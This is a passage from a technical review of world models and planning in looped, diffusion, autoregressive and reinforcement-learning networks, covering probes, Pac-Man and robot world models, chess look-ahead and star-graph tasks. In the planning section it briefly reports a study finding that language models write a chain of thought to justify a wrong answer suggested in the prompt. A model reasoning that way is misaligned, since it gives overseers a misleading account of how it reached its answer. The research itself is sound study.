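*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) looked for the stages that ordinary transformers go through from first layer to last, using measures such as how widely attention spreads. Huginn showed no recognisable stages, but each half of Ouro's looped block went through stages much like those of an ordinary Llama model. This fits the idea that Ouro repeats something close to a normal forward pass, whereas Huginn repeats a smaller update.

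The Jacobian lens measures influence on upcoming words, so it cannot detect content, including parts of a world model, that the network holds but is not currently using. A looped model could keep track of objects in a story without the lens detecting it until a question about them came up.

Wang and Reid studied only one trained network of each kind, so they cannot tell whether the differences come from the loss, the repeated input, the training data or the size of the loop. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) separates some of these by converting Ouro's design into Huginn's one feature at a time. Placing fixed layers before and after the loop brought the clearest gains, and the full Huginn design scored higher than Ouro's on all ten benchmarks. Applying the lens to the same series of models would show which feature determines whether a concept stays readable between loops,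 which benchmark scores do not measure.

### Image generators

The early evidence on images came from *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023), a study of a latent diffusion model, which compresses an image into a smaller array and denoises that. Although the model's training data contained no depth measurements, linear probes on its activations could estimate how far away each part of the scene was and whether it belonged to the main object or the background. They could do so early in denoising, when a person could make out little in the noisy image. Editing these activations changed the layout of the generated picture accordingly. The model passed much the same tests as Othello-GPT, but the study had no single-pass network for comparison, so it cannot show that diffusion represents scenes better.

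Later work produced an argument in diffusion's favour from classification. A diffusion model that generates images from labels can also choose a label for a photograph. With the photograph as $x$ in the flow-matching loss, the classifier tries each label $y$ and picks the one with which the network denoises best:

$$\hat y=\arg\min_y\ \mathbb{E}_{s,\varepsilon}\left[\lVert v_\theta(x_s,s,y)-(x-\varepsilon)\rVert^2\right].$$

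This works because a label that describes the photograph helps the network predict what lies under the noise. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) found in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* that such classifiers rely heavily on shape. Given a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, they tend to answer "cat", as people do, while many conventional classifiers answer "elephant". Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) found in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that generative classifiers also depend less on accidental clues, such as a background that usually accompanies one kind of animal. This is because a generator has to model the animal as well as the background, while a conventional classifier can stop learning once the background predicts the label.

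That explanation applies to any generative model, and Li, Kumar and Pathak report the same advantage for autoregressive classifiers. The diffusion classifier makes many separate one-pass predictions at different noise levels and averages their errors, without refining any of them. Its preference for shape is therefore evidence about what generative training teaches a network, not about the benefit of building an output in steps.

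The argument against diffusion comes from representation alignment, which Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Representation Alignment for Generation*. They take an encoder $e$ that someone has already trained to extract useful features from clean images in a single pass. While the diffusion model learns to denoise, an extra term in its loss rewards its own intermediate features $h_\theta$ for resembling the encoder's:

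$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{denoise}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\cos\big(p(h_\theta(x_s)),\,e(x)\big)\right].$$

Here $p$ is a small network that translates between the two sets of features and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reward. With this reward, the diffusion model reaches a given image quality after far less training. The speed-up shows that diffusion models learn these features slowly from denoising alone, since borrowing them should otherwise make little difference. The comparison isn't equal, though, because the encoder adds the benefit of its own data and training. A diffusion model may also still have these features after long training.

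### Physics in video and motion models

The best-known result for video initially favoured single-pass prediction, but the experiment compared two prediction targets, learned features and pixels, and did not test iteration. *Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) showed models pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible, as when an object vanishes, and used prediction error as a measure of surprise. Models that fill in hidden parts of a video in a space of learned features had higher prediction error on the impossible clips, while models that fill in pixels stayed closer to chance at telling the clips apart. Neither type of model refines its prediction over several passes.

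Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, extended the comparison to video diffusion. They ran the generation process backwards from real, clean videos to noise in 100 steps to obtain the intermediate states that would lead to each video. They trained linear probes on each block of the network to tell possible from impossible clips. At the halfway point, accuracy averaged over blocks and two benchmarks was 81% for the diffusion model Wan and 71% for V-JEPA 2, which predicts features in a single pass. A linear probe on the compressed video that Wan takes as input scored 50%, which is chance. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the denoising network constructs the physical information itself.

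These models differ in data, size and architecture, and the gap between them depends on what the probes have to recover. The diffusion models did no better than the single-pass encoders when the probes had to recover where a ball started and how fast it was thrown. Wan detected impossible events better than the other two diffusion models but was the worst of the three on speed, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation that a probe explains) of 0.88, against at least 0.99 for the others. The test for impossible events also needed examples labelled as impossible, which the test by Garrido and colleagues did not.

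With 20 backward steps instead of 100, the recovered noise still reproduced the video fairly well, but probe accuracy fell from 82% to 57%. Esmati and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the physical information lies along the exact path between noise and video. The drop may not be due to iteration, though, because each probe reads a single pass, and a coarse path may simply give that pass an input it was not trained to handle. They also note that Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026), in *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, found similar signals after adding noise directly to a clean video. That method takes only one pass of the network, so at least some of the signal doesn't need the repeated steps.

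Esmati and colleagues tested for causal effects by adding noise to one block's output throughout generation and scoring the finished video with their probes. Noise in Wan's early blocks changed the scores most, although the information was easiest to read at block 22 of 30. This is a much weaker test than the interventions on Othello-GPT, which changed one represented fact at a time. Damage to an early block passes through every later one, so we would expect a large effect whatever the block represents.

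A more basic objection concerns what it means for information to be hidden inside a diffusion model. Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, set out to find hidden physical knowledge in models that generate human movement. These models output the positions of joints, from which properties such as balance can be calculated exactly. At every denoising step they also produce an estimate of the finished motion. The network computes this estimate $\hat x$ from its activations $a$ and the noisy input $x_s$, so for any property $y$ of the final motion,

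$$I(y;\hat x)\le I(y;a,x_s),$$

where $I$ measures shared information. A probe on the activations has an advantage in principle, and if it beats one on the estimate, the reason may be only that the activations are easier to read. Ghorbani therefore gave both the same flexible, carefully tuned readout. The table shows how well each predicted the balance of the final motion a fifth of the way through denoising, in a 50-step model called MDM.

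| Readout | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Balance calculated directly from the estimate | 0.78 |
| Linear probe on a layer | 0.85 |
| Tuned readout of the layer | 0.86 |
| Tuned readout of the estimate | 0.89 |
| Tuned readout of both | 0.89 |

In the later rows, adding the layer to the estimate does not improve the prediction, so the first two rows are not evidence of hidden knowledge. The same holds for whether the body is in the air, and for a second motion model with a different design. The exception is how fast a jumping body falls. Early in denoising, MDM's layers add about 0.08 to the best $R^2$ obtainable from the estimate alone, so the network represents some information about falling speed before its partial output shows it. This gain shrinks as the estimate improves. In the second model, the gain was small and unreliable.

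Ghorbani also re-examined Wan's input, where the linear probe had found nothing. After a single fixed operation that measures how much each small region changes from frame to frame, a linear readout could pick the impossible clip from a pair 78% of the time. This is easier than judging clips one by one, so the figure is not comparable to Wan's 81%, but it shows that the input contains much of the relevant information. Wan's representation still counts as learned under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, because no linear function of the input reveals it, but the network may have needed little processing to make it linearly readable.

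### Networks trained on the same data

Of the differences described here between diffusion and autoregressive language models, only the redundancy of LLaDA's early layers was found by comparing models of similar size, and even those models were trained on different data. The comparison that favored video diffusion over V-JEPA 2 matched neither model size nor training data. Training both kinds of model on the same data would help, but it would create another problem.

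*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Vicentino, 2026) compares the training and output of one model of each type, both trained on the same 50 million tokens of simple stories for 20,000 steps. The autoregressive model began 99.8% of its stories with the same word, while the diffusion model's stories were more varied but less grammatical. The autoregressive model began to overfit by step 14,000, while the diffusion model was still improving at the end. Equal data and computation therefore did not bring the models to the same stage of learning, and anyone who probed both networks at step 20,000 would be comparing one that had trained for too long with one that had not finished.

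*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) shows that networks can learn the same task equally well but organise it differently. In the task, a walker on a square grid moves left, right, up or down and must reach a set endpoint after exactly 20 moves. Small transformers and recurrent networks learned to predict the next move from up to eight earlier ones. Both kinds of network learned from the same data and reached the lowest possible loss, and both use the same method of generation, one move at a time.

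The transformers find the walker's position with the shortcut described earlier for a robot on an open floor. Their first attention layer averages all past moves with about equal weight. After the moves right, right, up and left, for example, the average is a quarter of a step right and a quarter of a step up. If $(x_t,y_t)$ is the position after $t$ moves, the layer represents $x_t/t$, $y_t/t$ and roughly $\log t$. These three numbers account for 86 to 99% of the variation in the layer's activations, and later layers convert them into probabilities for the next move.

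This representation is richer than the next prediction requires. In one version of the task, obstacles leave the walker with the same two possible moves, with equal probabilities across three different places, but what can happen afterwards differs. The transformers still represent the three places separately. They also use nearly the same map for different endpoints and obstacles, and adapt only the later layers to each version.

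Linear probes could also read the position from the recurrent networks, but there it was mixed with other variation and did not form a separate stage. These networks update a hidden state after every move, which is closer to working through events in order than anything the transformer does in a single pass. Yet they were no better at the task than the transformer, and their map of the grid was less distinct.

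## How well the models learn an environment's dynamics

A network can represent the current state of an environment accurately and still be bad at predicting what happens next. In reinforcement learning, "world model" often refers only to the part that makes these predictions. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the narrow definition as a learned transition function $\hat T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, together with a predictor of reward.

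If researchers know the true rules, they can test a transition function in three ways. *Transition validity* is the share of predicted steps that the rules allow. *Rollout validity* is stricter, because the model predicts many steps in a row from its own earlier predictions, and a single illegal step spoils the whole rollout. A model that errs independently on 1% of steps gets through only 53% of 64-step rollouts without a mistake. *Calibration* measures whether the model predicts each outcome as often as it really occurs. If $p(x)$ is the true probability of outcome $x$ and $q(x)$ is the model's, the total variation distance is

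$$D=\tfrac12\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|,$$

which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the two never overlap. Suppose a ghost in a corridor moves left or right with equal probability. A model that always moves it left never breaks a rule, but its distance is 0.5.

### Four ways to predict a frame of Pac-Man

*Beyond Visual Fidelity*, a Microsoft study by Parisot, Fernandez Pradier and colleagues (2026), measures all three in a small version of Pac-Man built for the purpose. The 8×8-cell board has walls, pellets, a player and three ghosts that move at random. The models predict the next frame from up to 15 earlier frames and the player's next action.

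Turning an image into tokens usually loses detail, which complicates comparisons between token-based and continuous models. Here each cell has only seven possible contents, so a vocabulary of $7^4=2{,}401$ tokens covers every possible 2×2 patch without losing detail. The continuous models predict colours instead, and a program changes each predicted cell to the nearest legal colour before checking the frame and feeding it back to the model.

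The four designs combine tokens or colours with two ways of building the frame.

| Model | How it builds a frame | Passes of the main network |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical next-token | One patch after another | 16 |
| Categorical iterative | Masked diffusion over the whole frame | 16 |
| Continuous next-token | One patch after another, each refined from noise by a small extra network | 16, plus 800 of the small network |
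| Continuous iterative | Flow matching over the whole frame | 50 |

Parisot and colleagues trained four designs of tiny transformer three times each, all on the same data. The models have six layers and roughly equal capacity. Each takes more than one pass to produce a frame, so the study compares kinds of iteration and cannot show whether iteration itself helps.

All four models learned the deterministic rules. After 2 PFLOPs of training ($2\times10^{15}$ arithmetic operations), they moved the player correctly, kept the walls in place and removed the right pellets in nearly every predicted frame. The models differed almost entirely in their predictions of the ghosts.

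The categorical next-token model did best when it always chose the most likely token (greedy decoding). After those 2 PFLOPs, about 86% of its rollouts were still valid at step 64, which corresponds to an error on roughly one step in 400. But greedy decoding removes the randomness, so the model moves the ghosts the same way whenever it sees the same frames. The score therefore shows that the model learned which moves are legal, but doesn't show whether it learned how the ghosts behave.

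### Legal moves and likely moves

To measure calibration, Parisot and colleagues drew 32 predictions in each of 232 situations and compared the ghosts' predicted positions with the exact probabilities. The distances after 10 PFLOPs were as follows, with both categorical models sampling their tokens instead of choosing them greedily.

| Model | Distance from the true probabilities |
|---|---|
| Categorical next-token | 0.30 |
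| Continuous next-token | 0.33 |
| Continuous iterative | 0.34 |
| Categorical iterative | 0.67 |

A perfect model would still score above zero, because 32 draws cannot reproduce the probabilities exactly. If three ghosts each had two possible moves and all eight outcomes were equally likely, a perfect model would average about 0.18. With three moves each, and 27 equally likely outcomes, it would average about 0.36. The first three models may therefore be close to the best possible score, and only the last is clearly far from it.

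The categorical iterative model probably does badly because, like other masked diffusion models, it first fixes the draws to which it gave the highest probability, then redraws the rest. Suppose a ghost must end up in the left patch with probability ¼ or the right patch with probability ¾. If the first draw for the left patch contains the ghost, the model usually discards that draw because it keeps a more likely one from the right patch. The ghost ends up on the left only if the first draws show it in the left patch and not in the right, which happens with probability ¼ × ¼ = 1/16 instead of ¼. The network's predictions in this example are exactly right, so the error comes entirely from the generation procedure.

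In another experiment, Parisot and colleagues changed the number of ghosts and also tried ghosts that run away from the player. The table gives the percentage of rollouts that were still valid, averaged over all 64 steps.

| Model | 1 random ghost | 3 random | 5 random | 3 fleeing | 5 fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical next-token, greedy | 98 | 97 | 96 | 79 | 62 |
| Categorical next-token, sampled | 92 | 74 | 53 | 71 | 48 |
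| Categorical iterative, greedy | 99 | 96 | 93 | 74 | 54 |
| Categorical iterative, sampled | 95 | 80 | 71 | 65 | 42 |
| Continuous next-token | 70 | 47 | 28 | 65 | 45 |
| Continuous iterative | 60 | 19 | 10 | 56 | 34 |

The continuous models always start from random noise, so the fair comparison is with the sampled categorical rows. The categorical models do much better when the ghosts move randomly, but the gap is much smaller when the ghosts flee. With five fleeing ghosts, the continuous next-token model does slightly better than the sampled categorical iterative one. Part of the gap in the table also comes from the continuous models taking only 20 refinement steps here instead of 50.

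For the fleeing ghosts, Parisot and colleagues also counted rollouts as coherent if every ghost made a legal move, whether or not it fled. Many of the continuous iterative model's rollouts failed even this looser test, but most of those that passed also obeyed the fleeing rule. So the model seems to have learned where ghosts go but often fails to draw a consistent set of them, although the rollouts that stayed coherent may have been the easier ones. The continuous next-token model produced incoherent rollouts and also broke the fleeing rule in coherent ones. With three fleeing ghosts, about 66% of its rollouts were coherent at step 64, and about 57% of those followed the rule.

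Parisot and colleagues speculate that a continuous model produces sharper frames when only one future is likely, and incoherent mixtures when several are. In principle, repeated refinement should let a flow model settle on one outcome, as with the car at the fork, but a small network may not estimate the directions accurately enough to do this for several ghosts at once.

### More steps per frame

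An experiment in the study's appendix varies the number of steps while keeping the trained weights fixed, so any change must come from the number of steps. Increasing the steps from 20 to 50 improved rollouts for both continuous models. Increasing them to 100 brought a further modest gain for the next-token version and almost none for the whole-frame version.

Parisot and colleagues tried the categorical iterative model with 4, 8, 10, 12 and 16 steps, and 16 worked best. A frame has 16 patches, so with 16 steps the model fills them one at a time. With four steps it fills four patches at once, each independently, so a Pac-Man ghost on the border between two patches could appear in both or in neither. The extra steps probably help by keeping the parts of the frame consistent, since moving a ghost by one cell takes very little serial computation. A one-step version would have shown how much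 of the performance depends on iteration.

### From the maze to real roads

The second environment is a maze seen from inside, with three balls that bounce off the walls. The balls follow fixed rules, but the model cannot know the speed of a ball that has just come into view. Parisot and colleagues cut each image into 64 vertical strips and encoded them as tokens using either a lossless lookup table or a lossy learned code with 256 entries. Models using the lossy code were worse at reproducing the next frame exactly, but over 64 frames they labelled walls, balls and background about as well as models using the lookup table.

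With little training, categorical models again did better over long rollouts, but the continuous models had substantially narrowed the gap by 30 PFLOPs. Sampling produced more realistic videos than greedy decoding here, whereas greedy decoding was preferred in Pac-Man. Each model was trained only once, so small differences between them mean little.

Mousakhan and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Overcoming Challenges of Long-Horizon Prediction in Driving World Models*, where continuous flow matching beat token-by-token prediction on driving scenes. Parisot and colleagues point out that the tokens may have lost visual detail, so the result may not reflect dynamics alone. But losing detail did little harm over long rollouts in their own maze, which is some evidence against this explanation. Continuous prediction may also suit real roads, which have fine textures and smoothly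 varying positions that both toy worlds lack. Together, the two studies don't favour either method in general.

### World models that predict in one pass

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes V-JEPA 2-AC, which adds a single-pass world model for a robot arm to the V-JEPA 2 video encoder. A predictor with about 300 million parameters takes the encoder's features, the position of the arm and an action, and outputs the features of the next frame. It learned from less than 62 hours of robot video. Its loss adds the error on single steps to the error after two steps, where the second prediction builds on the first:

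$$\mathcal L=\frac1{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15}\lVert \hat z_{k+1}-z_{k+1}\rVert_1+\lVert \hat z^{(2)}_{3}-z_{3}\rVert_1.$$

Here $z_k$ is the encoding of frame $k$, $\hat z_k$ is the model's prediction of $z_k$ from real earlier frames, and $\hat z^{(2)}_3$ is its prediction of $z_3$ using its own prediction for the second frame.

The robot receives a picture of the goal and plans much as in LeCun's Mode-2, looking for actions that minimize the distance between the predicted features and the goal's. It samples many actions, keeps the best, samples new ones around them and repeats. After each move, it plans again. In two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, the arm reached within 4 cm of its target. When the researchers compared the predicted distance to the goal for different movements, it was smallest near the correct movement, which is direct evidence that the model had learned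 the effects of actions.

The iterative model in the comparison was Cosmos, Nvidia's video diffusion model, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 20 million hours of video. The researchers fine-tuned it on the same robot data and ran the same kind of search. V-JEPA 2-AC handled objects more successfully and took far less time to choose each action. Cosmos was slower because of its size and its denoising steps, since the search has to predict the result of every candidate action. The difference in success is harder to explain because the models predict different things (features for V-JEPA 2-AC, compressed video for Cosmos). The researchers also had to find suitable settings for Cosmos themselves, since no one had previously reported using it to control a robot.

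A model like V-JEPA 2-AC gives one prediction, which is a poor summary when several things could happen. Kerssies, Berton and colleagues (2026), in *A Frame is Worth One Token*, keep the single pass but let the model make many guesses. Their model, DeltaWorld, receives $K$ different random vectors and produces a future from each, and training corrects only the guess closest to what really happened:

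$$\mathcal L=\min_{k=1,\dots,K}\ \ell(\hat z^{k},z).$$

If a car at a fork turns left in the recording, training doesn't correct the guesses in which it turns right, so the model can still use them for other recordings. Generating a whole frame for each guess would take a lot of computation, so DeltaWorld compresses the change between two frames into one vector instead of the usual 1,024. The main version trains with 256 guesses. According to Kerssies and colleagues, its best guesses are closer to the real outcome than those of Cosmos, with less than 1/35 of the parameters and about 1/2,000 of the computation.

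Picking the best guess requires knowing the outcome, so this result shows that the real future is among the predictions but not that the model rates it as likely. The loss itself gives little reason to learn probabilities. Suppose the car goes left with probability $p$, and a random guess from the model goes left with probability $r$. The loss is high only when every guess misses, which has probability $p(1-r)^K+(1-p)r^K$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

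$$\frac{r}{1-r}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/(K-1)}.$$

With two guesses, $r=p$ and the model is calibrated. With 256 guesses and $p=0.9$, $r$ is about 0.502, so the ideal model predicts left and right almost equally often. This calculation ignores the limits of a real network, but it suggests that DeltaWorld would be better at listing possible futures than at estimating their probabilities. A robot that must avoid rare accidents could use such a list, but a robot that must choose the best action on average also needs the probabilities.

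DriftWorld, from Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftWorld*, trains a one-pass model differently. During training, the model generates several futures $x$ for the same situation. The loss pulls each one towards the real future $y$ and pushes it away from $\bar x$, a weighted average of the others in which similar futures count most:

$$x \;\to\; x+c\,(y-\bar x).$$

The factor $c$ shrinks as $x$ gets further from $y$. A recording in which the car turns right therefore has little effect on a prediction in which it turns left, whereas ordinary regression would pull that prediction towards the middle. Training also pushes predictions away from the current frame, so that the model doesn't simply predict that nothing changes. Diffusion improves its sample over many steps during generation, while drifting improves the whole distribution of samples during training. Unlike a distilled model,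 a drifting model needs no multi-step teacher.

On five sets of robot data, DriftWorld was at least 12 times faster than diffusion world models and produced frames of similar or better visual quality. A model can score well on visual quality while breaking the environment's rules, as the Pac-Man experiment shows, so a more useful test is whether it predicts which robot policies succeed. Lu, Chen and colleagues ran policies inside DriftWorld on three simulated tasks and found correlations of 0.96 to 0.996 between the policies' scores there and their true performance. They also report that using DriftWorld to choose among proposed actions raised the score on a block-pushing task from 0.635 to 0.772. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) introduced DriftWorld's training method and reports that a one-step robot policy trained with it was broadly competitive with a diffusion policy that takes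 100 steps.

DriftWorld predicts one to four frames per pass, so it still iterates over a longer rollout, as V-JEPA 2-AC and DeltaWorld do. None of the three refines each prediction, and so far skipping this step seems to do little harm in robot tasks where the next moment depends closely on the last.

### Refining each prediction

Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Looped World Models*, take the opposite approach and use a looped model to predict what an action will do. Each loop updates the state $h$ by

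$$h^{(j+1)}=A\,h^{(j)}+B\,e+R(h^{(j)},e),$$

where $e$ encodes the previous state, the observation and the action, $A$ and $B$ are learned matrices, and $R$ stands for the transformer layers. The entries of $A$ lie between 0 and 1, so it shrinks the old state a little each time. Lu, Wei and colleagues say that this makes long rollouts provably stable. The constraint covers only $A$, however, and not $R$, and a state that stays within bounds can still be wrong.

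Their model has about one billion parameters and predicts the text that appears after each action in two text-based games. After five actions in a row, it matched the game's text exactly in 68.4% of cases in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, against 47.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In AlfWorld, a set of household tasks, their model scored 51.6% and Claude scored 53.0%. Their model's ScienceWorld score hardly changed from the first action (67.2%) to the fifth.

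These results provide little evidence about the effect of looping. Claude is a general-purpose model, and exact matching favors models familiar with a game's wording. On questions about animal lifespans, for example, Claude scored 0% on exact matches but 61% on a measure of shared words. The study also does not test a model of the same size without loops or vary the number of loops, so the gains could come from the training data alone.

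*LaDi-WM* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides more useful controls. Its world model uses diffusion to predict the features of future camera images. A robot policy generates a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the results, and the policy uses those predictions to revise its actions. The table gives success rates on ten long manipulation tasks, with ten demonstrations per task.

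| Rounds of revision | Success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.8% |
| 1 | 60.7% |
| 2 | 68.7% |
| 3 | 67.9% |
| 4 | 68.2% |

The gains stop after two rounds. To check that the gains come from the predictions and not just from the extra input, Huang and colleagues replaced the predicted images with copies of the current one. The success rate was then 40.2%, no better than without revision.

The second round also helps less when the policy is trained on more demonstrations. In repeated evaluations, it raised average success from 59.9% to 68.1% with ten demonstrations per task, but only from 80.4% to 81.5% with thirty. The extra round seems to make up for what the policy did not learn in training.

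LaDi-WM also uses diffusion, another form of repetition, in both its policy and its world model. Running the policy for one denoising step or thirty made almost no difference (60.0% and 60.6%). Replacing diffusion in the world model with an ordinary transformer lowered success from 60.7% to 52.1% after one round of revision, and from 60.0% to 49.3% on a real robot. This is some of the better evidence that a diffusion world model predicts more usefully than a single-pass one. But Huang and colleagues did not report how the world model performs with fewer denoising steps, so the advantage may come from diffusion training rather than the repeated passes.

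### Physical laws or familiar cases

Kang and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video diffusion models on simulated balls that moved and collided according to simple mechanics, to test whether the models would learn the physical laws or only the examples they saw. The models' predictions were almost perfect when the balls' sizes and speeds fell within the training range. The models improved on new combinations of familiar elements when training covered more combinations. They failed outside the training range, even with larger models and more data.

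The errors suggested that the models were copying the closest training example. Colour mattered most in deciding which example was closest, followed by size, speed and shape. Given an unfamiliar pairing of colour and shape, a model tended to keep the colour and change the shape during the video. Prioritising colour is wrong for mechanics, since colour has no effect on a collision.

The Physics-IQ benchmark (2025) tests video models on filmed experiments with solids, fluids, light, heat and magnets. A model receives the beginning of an experiment and generates the rest, which the benchmark compares with what really happened. The systems tested, including Sora and Runway, did poorly, and those that made the most realistic videos did not predict the physics best. These systems are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but Parisot and colleagues found the same gap between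 realism and accuracy in a far simpler world.

Neither test isolates the effect of iteration. The transformer that failed to learn Newton's law from orbits predicted one position at a time without diffusion, so denoising models are not the only ones that learn specific cases instead of general laws. The format of the data changed what that transformer learned, and the same could be true of video. Researchers have used probes to find physical information inside video diffusion models, but a model can contain such information and still generate a ball that moves incorrectly.

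### Learning to predict without a prediction loss

The models described so far all learned dynamics because their training rewarded accurate predictions. *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (Freeman, Metz and Ha, 2019) removed that reward. The agent had to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and balance it, but it saw the real environment only at random moments. The rest of the time, a small network produced a substitute observation from the previous observation and the agent's action. Freeman and colleagues trained this network and the agent's policy together, rewarding only performance on the task.

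The agent still solved the task when it saw one frame in ten, and it succeeded about half the time with one in twenty. To find out whether the network had learned how the pole moves, Freeman and colleagues trained new policies entirely on the network's substitute observations and tested them on the real cart. Some could swing the pole up and balance it briefly. This worked best when the original agent had seen only about 3 to 5% of frames. When that agent saw more, it could manage without predictions, and the network did not learn the dynamics.

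The emergent model was far from exact. In one case, its imaginary pole balanced at a slight angle instead of upright. The model had mainly learned the hard part, the swing, because the agent could keep an upright pole steady by observing it occasionally. Even so, policies trained inside these models did better on the real cart than policies trained inside a network of the same size that had learned to predict observations directly. This advantage disappeared when the direct predictor was ten times as wide.

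Here repetition does affect what a network learns. With one real frame in twenty, the network has to run on its own output for about 20 steps at a time, so its predictions must remain useful after many repetitions. V-JEPA 2-AC's two-step loss applies the same pressure more weakly. But the cart has only a few variables, and rewarding an agent for one task doesn't push it to learn dynamics that the task doesn't need. Freeman and colleagues illustrate this with an easier problem, keeping an upright pole balanced. A controller designed for a pole with randomly chosen dynamics will often balance the real one too, even though the model behind it predicts almost nothing correctly.

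## Planning

A system plans when its representation of later states affects its present choice. A robot in a maze plans, for example, if it turns left because it has worked out that the corridor on the right is a dead end. But a robot can also get out of many mazes by keeping one hand on the wall, which requires it to represent only the wall beside it, not the exit or the corridors ahead. Reaching a goal is therefore weak evidence of planning. Intervening on what a network represents about the future gives better evidence.

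Agents that search with a separate world model, such as V-JEPA 2-AC, are built to plan. In a network that only outputs a move or a word, any planning has to happen in the activations or in the partial output. Repeated passes could improve a plan inside the network, or they could make such a plan unnecessary.

### Looking ahead within one pass

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a tree search, but the network alone can also pick a move in a single pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) studies the network without the search. The network is a transformer that keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can alter the vector for one square at a time.

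To test whether a chess network looks ahead, Jenner and colleagues chose tactical puzzles that have a single best line of play and are hard to judge without considering later moves. Suppose a knight sacrifice works only because a rook can then give mate on h8. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on what it stores at h8. They tested this with activation patching, which replaces the activations at one square with those from a different position. Patching the squares where later moves in the best line would land had an unusually large effect on the probability of the correct first move. They also found an attention head that carries information from the square of a later move back to the square of an earlier one. Setting the one attention entry for that connection to zero made the correct move much less likely.

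These experiments followed one line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which would be closer to search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that Leela considers alternatives and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far ahead it looks depends strongly on the position.

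However, look-ahead does not always determine Leela's move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the interventions on "forgotten" puzzles, where the solution appears partway through the network but is lost before the output. The look-ahead mechanism still operates in these puzzles, but learned preferences override it. A probe could therefore find the right continuation in a position where Leela plays the wrong move.

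Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found similar planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic. Before it begins a line of verse, the model represents words that could rhyme at the end. After a first line ending in "grab it", for example, it represents "rabbit" at the line break. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The earlier words in the line changed to suit the new ending.

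Claude writes the line over many passes, but its plan exists before the first pass adds a word. The rhyming word doesn't appear in the text until the end, so the model isn't storing its plan in the text. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares several language models and reports planning circuits that parallel those in Haiku. It also points to a less welcome sign of planning, which is that models often write a chain of thought to justify a wrong answer suggested in the prompt. To do this, they must already be considering that answer before they write the reasoning. In such cases, the model decides on its answer before it writes the steps.

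Both networks represent a later state and use it within a single pass, so planning does not require multiple passes. However, the number of layers limits how far ahead a network can plan in one pass.

### Plans that improve with repetition

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent called DRC that updates a recurrent hidden state several times before each move. DRC has no separate world model or search program, and it learned to play from reward.

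Bush and colleagues used probes to decode from the hidden state where the agent would go and where it would push the boxes. They then tracked these plans as they formed and intervened on them, and the agent's behaviour changed to match the altered plans. The planning process resembles a bidirectional search that extends several partial routes at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

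During training, these plans emerged together with an ability to benefit from extra computation before acting. This is good evidence that iteration can enrich an internal model, because the extra updates improve the network's internal representation of the future. However, the fact that the plans and the ability emerged together is only a correlation. A feedforward network with enough layers might form a similar plan in one pass, as Leela does.

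### A task that is hard forwards and easy backwards

Much of the argument over planning in language models concerns a very small task. A star graph has a centre with several arms. Take one with three arms: 5→8→2→6, 5→3→9→1 and 5→7→4→10. The model reads the edges in random order,

9→1, 5→7, 2→6, 5→3, 4→10, 8→2, 5→8, 3→9, 7→4,

and must then give the path from 5 to 1. The answer is 5, 3, 9, 1.

When the model writes the path forwards, the first step is the hard one. Three edges leave 5, and none of them shows where its arm ends. To choose 3, the model has to find that 9 leads to 1, that 3 leads to 9 and that 5 leads to 3 before it writes anything. Every later step takes one lookup. Writing the path backwards is easier because only one edge leads into each node, so the model can write 1, then 9, then 3 without having to choose between arms.

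Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, used this task to argue that ordinary language-model training can prevent a model from learning to plan. Under teacher forcing, the model sees the true path up to each point, so when it has to predict 9, it has already seen 3 and can look up the edge 3→9. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its audience's reactions.

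The cheat works for every step except the first, so only one token in each answer rewards the model for finding the right arm. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments, this was not enough for the models to learn to find it. They chose an arm at random, so with five arms they were right about a fifth of the time. When given a different first step, they followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

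They then removed the true path from the input during training, so that the model had to predict every node from the graph and the question alone. Without the true path to rely on, models could learn the first step. No prediction depended on an earlier node in the answer, so the improvement came from the training signal and not from repeated passes. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) notes that the method did not work consistently.

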